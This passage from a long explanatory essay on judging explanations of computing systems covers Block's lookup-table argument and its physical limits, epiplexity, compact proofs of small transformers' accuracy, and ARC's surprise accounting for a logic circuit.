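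The second step works out how much storage that capacity would need. A table that covers half of all conversations needs half of the entries. At five bits per word, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible conversations of 200 words. Shieber sets the upper limit on storage at one bit per cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, because physicists think nothing could be stored at a smaller scale. The part of the universe that could affect us would then hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that filled all of this storage would still cover at most one 200-word conversation in 10¹⁰¹, and would almost certainly fail the first random test.

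Once a conversation reaches about 670 bits, which is roughly 140 words or less than a minute of speech, there are more possible conversations than the universe could store. Each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations, so errors in estimating the size of the universe hardly matter. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a test of 800 words would be long enough.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) recalculates the limit to include the time a reply takes to travel from where the machine stores it. A reply stored at the edge of the universe would take billions of years to arrive.

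| Where the machine stores its table | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, at the maximum density | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older, at the same density | 37.2 seconds |
| The largest sphere that a signal could cross from edge to centre during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at the same density | 23.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

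In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber writes that he assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. The calculation also relies on estimates of how much information English carries (one bit per character) and how fast people speak (200 words a minute), but neither could be wrong by enough to make a table covering an hour of conversation possible. The judge's choice of questions matters more. As Shieber points out, a judge who keeps to topics the programmers expected learns very little, because they could have prepared those conversations in advance. The argument applies only to machines that store each conversation separately.

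### Comparing a program with the shortest possible table

The same reasoning works with any known limit on a system's size, so we usually don't need to appeal to the size of the universe. Tests alone can never rule out a table, because the table might contain exactly the inputs tested. But such a table must grow with every new test, while a program that computes a function stays the same length. If a system's program is shorter than the shortest table that could have passed the tests, the system is not a table.

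To find the length of the shortest table, suppose it stores a codeword for every tested input and every output, m codewords in all. If they are all different, they need at least log₂ m bits each on average, because making some shorter forces others to be longer, so the table takes at least m log₂ m bits. If some entries repeat, the frequent ones can have shorter codewords, and the minimum is the sum of nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) over the different entries, where nᵢ is the number of copies of entry i.

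For example, a sealed box might contain a program of one million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. A table would need a million bits to hold about 63,000 strings, which is 31,500 inputs and as many outputs. After 31,500 correct answers, we can be sure that the box does not contain a table. We still don't know that it adds zeros to every string, since a different rule might give the same answers for all the strings we tried.

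The result depends on what counts as a table. The formula assumes that the table stores its inputs, but a table whose rows are in a fixed order can leave the inputs out, as the table for addition modulo 113 does. The formula also assumes that the code shortens entries one at a time. If the code could use patterns across rows, a "compressed table" could be any program, including one that adds a thousand zeros.

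A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of storage. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, so the model couldn't store even one bit for each. If it responds sensibly to most of them, it is not simply looking up answers, although it may still store many separate facts.

### Where the table came from

McDermott agrees that the table is impossibly large. He objects that Block treats the machine as trivial without asking how anyone could have made its table.

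Block's programmers would have to imagine every conversation, so McDermott pictures them as actors playing Aunt Bertha. If an actor types the replies live, the judge is talking to the actor. Now suppose that 10³⁶⁷ actors each prepare a reply to one possible next remark, and the machine passes on whichever reply fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could also work two turns ahead, then three, and so on until they had prepared the whole tree before the judge arrived. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to actors. He concludes that a table made this way should be barred from the test, just as a two-way radio should be.

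Block had already discussed the radio. He thinks it differs from his machine because the person at the other end hears the questions. He also says that the machine would be equally unintelligent if its table had come about by a cosmic accident, since its processing would be just as simple.

McDermott prefers a third origin for the table. Suppose that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a person's mind. The program can pass through only a finite number of states in one hour, so an automatic procedure could expand it into a table of every conversation it might have in that time, without anyone having to imagine the replies. McDermott regards this table as an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. He thinks that if we are willing to say the program has beliefs, we should say the same of the table.

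The program and the finished table need different mechanistic explanations, whatever we decide about beliefs. Changing the program so that Aunt Bertha forgets her husband's name changes her replies in an enormous number of conversations, while overwriting one entry in the table changes one reply in one conversation. The program explains why the table's entries make sense and agree with each other, but it no longer causes anything the machine does. The table's origin therefore matters if we want to explain why the replies are sensible, but matters much less if we want to explain how the machine gets from a remark to a reply.

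Attempts to shrink the table are more relevant to the mechanism. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine to repeat it. A pure tree needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, even though the branches are otherwise the same. A machine with a register to store the name needs only one branch. McDermott forbids such shortcuts because someone who adds enough of them is no longer describing a trivial machine and has started doing artificial intelligence research. Block is more permissive and suggests combining a small number of trees with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords.

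One register would make little difference to a tree as large as McDermott's. But it would give researchers a part to intervene on, since replacing "Pradeep" with "Michio" would change the later replies predictably. A table that shared enough branches to fit inside a real computer would have many such parts, and an explanation could describe how they work together.

### Ruling out a table as an explanation

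So far we have used the size of the table to show that a system does not work by looking things up. Even when we already know this about a system, as we do about Aunt Bertha, someone might still offer a table as the explanation of what it does. We can't object that the table would not fit inside her head, because an explanation does not have to fit inside the thing it explains.

Intervention tests do not rule out the table either. It goes from input to output in one step, like the 16-row table for comparing pairs of objects. It has no internal variable to exchange, so it passes as a causal abstraction as long as its replies are right.

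An intervention test can't distinguish a lookup table from a formula that gives the same outputs. In a causal model, the rule for a variable is a mathematical function, meaning a pairing of inputs with outputs. A short formula and a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ rows are the same function if they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, so the two causal models are identical.

Requiring an explanation to have at least one internal variable doesn't rule out a table, because we can split the lookup into two steps. First the input determines a row number, R, and then R determines the output. We can match this to a layered network by letting R correspond to an entire hidden layer that no connections bypass, and giving two inputs the same row if they produce the same activations in that layer. If we replace all the layer's activations with those from a source input, the network outputs its answer for the source,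 and the table does the same if we replace R with the source's row number. Every interchange intervention therefore succeeds, however the network computes its answers.

To reject the table as an explanation, we have to count its length against it. Even at one bit per reply, a table for 100 words of questions takes 10⁴⁰⁰ bits. McDermott expects a computational model of Aunt Bertha to be far smaller, even if it needed about as many processors as the brain has neurons or synapses. The model's total length under a two-part code is therefore much shorter than the table's.

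The same code excludes the table as an explanation of Aunt Bertha because the table is too long, but it gives the wrong result for Block's machine. If an automatic procedure made the machine's table by expanding a model of Aunt Bertha, the model is the shortest description of the machine's replies, even though the machine works by looking them up. Here, an intervention excludes the model as an explanation of the machine. The table correctly predicts that overwriting one stored reply affects only that reply, and the model has no stored reply to overwrite.

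### Limits on computing time

Block's table is long but fast to use, because a conversation with 50 exchanges follows only one path through the tree. McDermott points out that the table would even have to store pauses, since Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

A short program, however, can be too slow to run. A few lines of code can find a factor of a large number by trying every possible divisor in turn, but for a 2,048-bit number this could mean about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Such a description may be correct and very short, but nobody can use it to predict what a system will do. Readers have limited memory and computing time, and a criterion can account for this by defining the best explanation relative to those limits.

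Daniel Dennett suggested to Block a limit of this kind on intelligence itself. On this proposal, a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which the work multiplies with each extra step of the task. Block answers that this is already a condition on internal processing, which is what he was arguing for. He also finds it ambiguous, because some version of his table might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while human beings might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether. Shieber observes that in Block's machine the storage explodes rather than the search, and replaces the condition with a limit on storage.

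A limit on time alone would also allow some unhelpful explanations. Block imagines a computer that reproduces a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in the body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so the work need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but he doubts that the computer would be thinking. As an explanation, the calculation is unhelpful for the same reason as a complete trace of a microprocessor's transistors.

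Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit length and time together. They start from the two-part code and allow only hypotheses that run quickly enough. A hypothesis here is a program P that assigns a probability to every string of n bits. Within a time limit T, it must be able both to calculate the probability of a given string and to produce random strings with the right probabilities. For data X drawn from some source, the best program P* is the one that minimises

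|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The smallest sum is the time-bounded description length. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data, and the second term, evaluated for P*, its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure a reader can find within the time bound, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that reader.

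If the data are a million coin tosses, the best program is a very short one that gives every string the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero and time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. If the data are instead 010101… half the time and 101010… the other half, both quantities are small, because a short program describes both patterns and one more bit identifies which occurred. Allowing more time can never increase the smallest possible sum of the two quantities, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one.

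Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. In one method, they add up the gap between the network's prediction error and its final value over the course of training. The total approximates the number of bits the network has learned from the data.

### Output that only looks random

The time limit makes the greatest difference for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and the seed together are a short description of the output, and the generator runs quickly. Yet if the generator is secure, a reader who doesn't know the seed can't distinguish the output from coin tosses in any reasonable time.

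Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a reader limited to polynomial time, the output of any secure generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. (Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.) Whether secure generators exist depends on an unproven assumption that most cryptographers accept.

The time limit matters because it rules out the ideal hypothesis. That hypothesis gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ to the output of each seed (assuming that no two seeds give the same output) and zero to every other string. We can easily draw a random string from it by picking a random seed and running the generator. But to calculate the probability of a given string, we have to know whether any seed produces it, and trying them all would take about 10⁷⁷ runs. The best hypothesis within the time limit is that the output consists of coin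 tosses.

Any particular output has a short, fast program, since someone who knew the seed could write it into the program. The output's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is therefore small even when we count only fast programs. Finzi and colleagues get a different answer because their hypothesis has to be fixed before anyone chooses the seed. The reader fails because finding the program takes too long, and a limit on the program's running time would not capture the time needed to find it.

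Suppose a sealed box has 20 input switches and one output light, and uses the generator's output to decide when the light comes on. The switches have 1,048,576 settings, so a table of the box's behaviour takes about a million bits. A bounded reader who has only the table can't shorten it, so the table is the best explanation available to that reader. If the reader opens the box and finds the generator and the seed, they have a much shorter explanation and need no extra computing time to use it. Examining the inside of a system can reveal a short description that no feasible study of its outputs would find.

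In other cases, a reader with limited time needs a longer explanation than one with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine how the cells of a grid switch on and off. A reader with unlimited time could predict the grid by applying the rules. A reader with less time does better to learn which patterns of cells move across the grid and what happens when they collide. Describing these patterns takes more bits than stating the rules, but it makes prediction faster. Engineers get a similar benefit from describing a chip in terms of adders and registers instead of simulating every transistor.

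But Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to compare sets of training data, and a high value does not mean that someone has explained the data well. To judge an explanation of a machine, we would use the time-bounded description length, and we would still have to check separately that the description matches the machine's internal steps.

### Choosing a limit

These definitions require someone to choose the time limit. Polynomial time is convenient for proofs, but it describes how running time grows as problems get longer, so it doesn't determine whether ten minutes is too long for a particular machine. Finzi and colleagues expect narrower differences to matter in machine learning too, such as the difference between quadratic and higher-degree polynomial time. Shieber's limit on storage has a clear physical basis, but it is far too high for judging explanations, since a table with a billion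 rows fits on a phone and no one could learn much by reading it.

An explicit time limit lets us say precisely how an explanation depends on its reader. Two readers with different amounts of time may have different best descriptions of the same system, and anyone can check which description is shorter within each limit. The best description also depends on what the reader already knows. Finzi and colleagues allow for this with a conditional version of their measure, in which the program can use a given string whose length isn't counted, such as the generator's seed or a trigonometry textbook. Whether a description is the shortest for a given time limit and string is then an objective question, but someone has to decide which reader the explanation is for. The number of steps is also a poor guide to whether a person will find the description intelligible.

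Tables inside larger programs are harder to classify. A program that squares the last digit of a number can discard the other digits and then look up the answer in a table with ten rows. The program as a whole is not a lookup table, because it works for numbers of any length, and even the shortest table that listed all those numbers would soon be longer than the program. But its second step is a lookup, so an explanation that left out the ten rows would be incomplete. The right explanation of many systems may consist of a short procedure and a list that can't be shortened.

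The length of a description is least informative when a system has few possible inputs. The circuit that compares two pairs of objects can be written as (a==b)==(c==d), which takes 112 bits at eight bits per character. A table of its 16 answers takes only 16 bits, even though the circuit explains how the handmade network works. If each object could be any of 100 shapes, the table would need 100 million answers, while the formula would stay the same. But if the network accepts only zeros and ones, the larger table describes inputs it never receives. A small range of inputs does let researchers check any claim about the outputs by running the network on every input.

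## A small transformer that finds the largest number

Running a network on every input, or brute force, shows exactly how often it is right but not how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore judges an explanation by how good a guarantee it supports and how much computation the proof takes.

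### How the network finds the maximum

The main experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained from different random starting weights. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the transformers answer 99.92 per cent of them correctly on average.

Each network has one layer with a single attention head. The head's attention circuit gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its output circuit determines what each number contributes to the score for every possible answer from 0 to 63. The head combines these contributions in proportion to the weights. A direct path bypasses the head and adds a small contribution from the last number. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

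Gross and colleagues found that the attention circuit gives more weight to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The output circuit copies numbers, so each number mainly raises its own score. For the input (5, 38, 40, 12), 40 gets about 92 per cent of the weight and 38 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 contains nothing larger. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

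### What the proofs prove

Each theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here M(t) is the network's output on input t, l is the correct answer, and f is a score. The theorem is that the average score over a stated distribution of inputs is at least b. In these experiments f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

A proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written by people, that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The second is the record of that program computing b from one network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy. The shortest proof does no computation and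 guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero. This bound is called vacuous because it holds for every network.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion operations.

The next proof relies mostly on the architecture. Because the head takes a weighted average, two different wrong numbers can't distort the result more than the worse of them would if it filled both places. The program can therefore show that the network is right about (5, 38, 40, 12) by checking only inputs that have 40 as the largest number, 12 as the last, and at most one other number from the original input, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (38, 38, 40, 12). It also assumes the least favourable order, which barely weakens the guarantee because order hardly matters. The number of cases grows roughly with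 the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

The subcubic proofs need the interpretation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. A number's weight depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. A number well below the maximum gets so little weight that the program can assume a worst-case contribution from it instead of checking each value. The program makes a similar worst-case assumption about the direct path.

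These assumptions weaken the guarantee. On (39, 39, 40, 39), the largest number gets only about 53 per cent of the weight, so even a small allowance for the direct path may prevent the program from certifying a correct answer.

Some of the loss is avoidable. If one quantity is 0 whenever another is 10, and vice versa, their sum is always 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this kind of error by moving the predictable part of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. This raises the guarantee of the basic subcubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

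Other subcubic proofs use the fact that one pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", accounts for almost everything the attention circuit does. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The program computes this pattern and bounds the effect of everything else.

| Proof | Main fact it uses | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
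| Cubic | the head takes a weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Basic subcubic | weight depends on a number's size, not on the last number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Single attention pattern | one pattern dominates the attention circuit | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Single pattern, cheaper limit on the rest | the same | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last two proofs take at least as many operations as the basic subcubic proof and guarantee less. The number of operations they need for the attention calculation grows more slowly with the size of the network, but these networks are too small for that advantage to show.

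The cubic proof saves rapidly more computation over brute force as the number of inputs grows. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

### Length, tightness and faithfulness

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but they left less of the network's behaviour unexplained. The researchers measured the unexplained part by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the behaviour if a proof's structural assumptions hold. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰ parameters, one for every score on every input. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the subcubic proofs leave about 2¹² or 2¹³.

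They also examined whether, for a given type of proof, a more faithful interpretation gives a better guarantee. The attention circuit is closer to a single pattern in some of the 151 networks than in others, and the proofs that rely on this pattern gave higher guarantees for the networks that were closer to it. In the clearest case, closeness accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. This is good evidence that the tightness of a guarantee reflects how faithful the interpretation is, though other things clearly affect it too.

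### Small errors without structure

The main obstacle is that no interpretation fits exactly. The attention circuit is a product of four matrices (grids of numbers), and each is close to a single pattern. But a proof that replaces all four with their approximations has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was trivial.

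In an invented example, 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs. Their sum is usually around 100, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a sum of 10,000. The program could calculate how the errors combine by multiplying out the matrices, but the proof was supposed to avoid that computation.

Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless and suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, people could understand everything systematic about a network and still be unable to prove a useful bound. One response is to use heuristic explanations, which estimate errors instead of bounding them.

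### Modular addition and group operations

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into and comes out of the middle layer of their modulo-113 network, but not how its neurons do the calculation. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied that calculation in related networks that add modulo 59. These networks average the positions of a and b on the circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, and doubling its angle gives the direction for a + b.

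Yip and colleagues found that the neurons double the angle by approximating an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), the wave that is highest at the right answer. They could calculate an upper limit on the error of this approximation without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Their limits were 48 to 70 per cent of the typical size of the integral, where a limit of 100 per cent would be uninformative. The actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent. The limits were so much higher largely because gaps and overlaps between rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much. Their result also covers only the middle layer and does not guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

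Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare contradictory explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues had argued instead that the neurons sort rearrangements into cosets, which are sets that share a feature, such as where one object ends up.

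Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had found part of the structure. In their account, the neurons use a small set of vectors that each rearrangement permutes. An ideal network of this kind has a symmetry that gives the right answer the same margin over the other answers on every input, so a single run checks all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

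This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. But for about half of the networks, the guarantee was close to zero. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found gaps in their understanding. 45 networks did not fit their explanation, for example because some of the necessary neurons were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent.

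The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, since the explanation includes true observations and their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound only weak evidence against it. The intervention tests turned out to be weak evidence for the coset explanation, because Stander and colleagues' interventions, which had seemed to support it, gave similar results on a network that could not work that way.

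### Attempts on language models

People had to write a new proof for each of these tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this with a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes the activations in many layers as combinations of a few features. The same procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. If ε is the limit on the error after a layer, K is the most that the next layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the new error in that layer, then the limit after the next layer is

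Kε + δ

If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error in the first layer's input could grow by a factor of 1,024. For a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound within one middle layer but not for the whole network.

*BlockCert* (2025) combines errors across a whole transformer, but it measures them on sample prompts and assumes limits on how much each layer can magnify them. It therefore offers no guarantee for all possible inputs.

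Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower result about replacement networks, which imitate parts of a language model using features that people can label. The result is an upper limit on the imitation's error in a single layer, for a given sentence and variants of it with synonyms. In GPT-2, a small model by current standards, the errors in the later layers were arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. Training one replacement with the proof in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent. The programs that check such limits can't yet handle the full model.

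Other researchers use automatic solvers to check claims about circuits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) restricts every such claim to a declared set of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs and a related method for finding circuits with guarantees still work only on small models. Compact proofs have scaled well to longer inputs for a simple task, but not to large networks.

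### Compact proofs and the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs one of the most promising ways to evaluate explanations. (Jaburi is also an author of the study of group operations.) They judge methods by explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

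Accuracy and precision come from the Bayesian tradition. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the observed data, and precision rewards explanations that rule out more possibilities. Another Bayesian virtue, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation predicts the observations together than one at a time. Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which means success with data that wasn't available when the explanation was proposed.

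From Karl Popper and David Deutsch they take the requirements that an explanation be falsifiable and hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it do not improve

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

The last tradition values explanations that appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between valid explanations.

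Compact proofs do well because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity, and because precise explanations lead to tighter bounds. The brute-force proof corresponds to a complete trace of the network's computation, which is not simple and does not unify the inputs, since it treats each one separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast the compact-proofs approach with how researchers judge circuits found by causal abstraction, which they think pays too little attention to how different circuits fit together. The two also acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

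Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the computation needed to check a proof as a measure of its simplicity. This is an unusual meaning of simplicity, since a short program can take a long time to run. Compact proofs penalise slowness but hardly length. It is also unclear how much they favour fruitfulness, because the theorem concerns a fixed distribution of inputs and an explanation gets no credit for predictions beyond it.

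### Whether a short proof needs the mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a non-vacuous bound generally requires a causal-mechanistic explanation. The cubic proof is hard to reconcile with this claim. It reduces the computation by a factor of four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points, yet someone could write it without knowing that the network favours larger numbers or copies them. The program checks the remaining cases to determine whether the network works. Adding the rest of the interpretation reduces the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

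Gross and colleagues can reply that knowing the architecture is a modest kind of mechanistic understanding, and that proofs with less than cubic complexity usually give vacuous bounds unless they use the interpretation. The second point is based on the strategies they tried, and they have not proved that every short proof must use the mechanism. They say only that shorter proofs "seem to require" more understanding.

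Better programming can also shorten a proof. For example, storing intermediate results reduces the number of operations without adding insight into the network. And an insight may not shorten the proof if structureless errors outweigh its effect. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights, although the proofs did confirm details such as how little the direct path depends on the last number. Proof length is therefore most informative when two explanations of the same network support different guarantees with similar amounts of computation, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

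The criterion does handle lookup tables well. Someone could offer a table of all 16.8 million answers as an explanation, but the program would have to check it by running the network on every input, so the table saves no computation over brute force. If a network's answers had no pattern, though, brute force might be the best proof available, and no explanation would then do better than the table by this criterion.

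### What a guarantee of accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is only a narrow part of a network's behaviour to explain. The networks in the main experiment get about 13,000 inputs wrong on average, and a lower bound on accuracy explains none of these mistakes. Even a perfectly tight bound can leave most of what a network does unexplained. For example, a network that always outputs the last of its four numbers finds the maximum about 26 per cent of the time, and a very short proof could show this. The same bound would hold for a network that outputs the last number when it is the largest and something arbitrary otherwise.

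Gross and colleagues' theorem allows other scores, so a researcher could instead prove how often the network outputs the last number. That would distinguish the two networks, but the researcher has to suspect the rule before choosing the score.

A proof rules out failures that a test on a sample can miss. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers built so that researchers can convert them into readable code. Some of the resulting programs scored perfectly on sampled tests, yet an automatic verifier found inputs on which they failed. One failed on a sequence of seven 4s, although its training had allowed both that symbol and that length. But the verifier could check only small sets of inputs.

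The right answer for a language model is often unclear, so researchers usually measure its average loss in predicting the next word of existing text instead of its accuracy. We could prove a tight guarantee about this average and still learn almost nothing about a rare kind of reply, because rare replies hardly affect the average.

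## A logic circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run because proofs have to allow for the worst possible combination of small errors. ARC instead looks for explanations that support a best estimate, and scores them by counting bits of coincidence. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates the scoring with a logic circuit that ARC's Jacob Hilton built for the purpose.

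The circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In its top half, seven AND and OR gates combine the inputs in pairs until one value remains. The bottom half does this to the same inputs with seven gates of its own, and a final OR gate combines the two results. Any wire into a gate may have a NOT gate on it, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

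### Counting the surprise

Surprise accounting measures how much of a coincidence the circuit's behaviour is once we have an explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the circuit that had to hold for the explanation to fit, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is. In both terms, something with probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits.

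With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs in a row are worth 256 bits.

A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying which takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415, bits. All 256 outputs together carry 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the gate gives a total of 107.25.

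The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, so the two halves start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. In later layers, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does.

The AND and OR gates, which we still treat as random, determine how much of this correlation reaches the final gate. If two corresponding gates are of different types, opposite inputs give opposite outputs. If they are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. The correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers and reaches the final gate as −0.125. This raises the probability of a TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits of surprise. But noticing the pattern takes one bit for each of the 15 pairs of wires, so the explanation is now 16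 bits long. The total is 107.17 bits, almost the same as before, because the 15 extra bits removed only 15.08 bits of surprise.

The pattern of NOT gates becomes much more useful once we notice that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. By one of De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). For example, if a is TRUE and b is FALSE, an AND gate in the top half outputs FALSE. The matching OR gate in the bottom half receives FALSE and TRUE, and outputs TRUE. No correlation is lost, so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, and one of the two is always TRUE. Noticing the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

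| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

### Whether 23 bits is the minimum

Hilton made the top half by choosing its gates at random, then copied it, negated the copy and joined the two halves with an OR. Random choices have no pattern, so he did not expect any explanation to score below 23 bits.

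The 23 bits also match the amount of selection that went into the circuit. The circuit has 15 gates, each AND or OR, and 30 wires, each with or without a NOT gate, which makes 45 binary choices. The mirror pattern fixes 23 of them once the other 22 are made, so about one random circuit in 8.4 million would have the pattern. ARC proposes this comparison as a general test. If an explanation's total surprise equals the number of bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one.

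Hilton allows that his construction might be redundant by accident, and it is, slightly. The final OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one half is TRUE, so the halves need not be exact negations of each other. If there were no NOT gates after the first layer, for example, a pair of OR gates would work as well as an OR and an AND. In general, only one of the four combinations at each position would break the argument. Noticing that the circuit avoids it takes log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits instead of 1. The seven positions then take 2.9 bits instead of 7, and the total falls to about 18.9. A match with the amount of optimisation is therefore a good reason to stop searching, but it does not prove that the explanation is the best.

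### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The explanation that mentions only the final OR gate treats the rest of the circuit as random. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. In such an explanation, we assume by default that a system has no structure, make the best estimate we can, and revise that estimate whenever someone points out structure we missed. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the natural estimate if we treat the digits as random.

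A proof never needs revising, but it has to rule out every kind of structure that could make its conclusion false. This is often impossible in practice because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. Researchers who study neural networks already reason heuristically. If they find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds into another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect unless they have found one.

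Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) try to make such reasoning precise in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They describe a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and an argument π and outputs an estimate G(Y | π). Like a proof checker, it relies on someone else to supply the arguments. It follows the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022, and so treats two parts of an expression as independent unless it is given an argument that they are connected.

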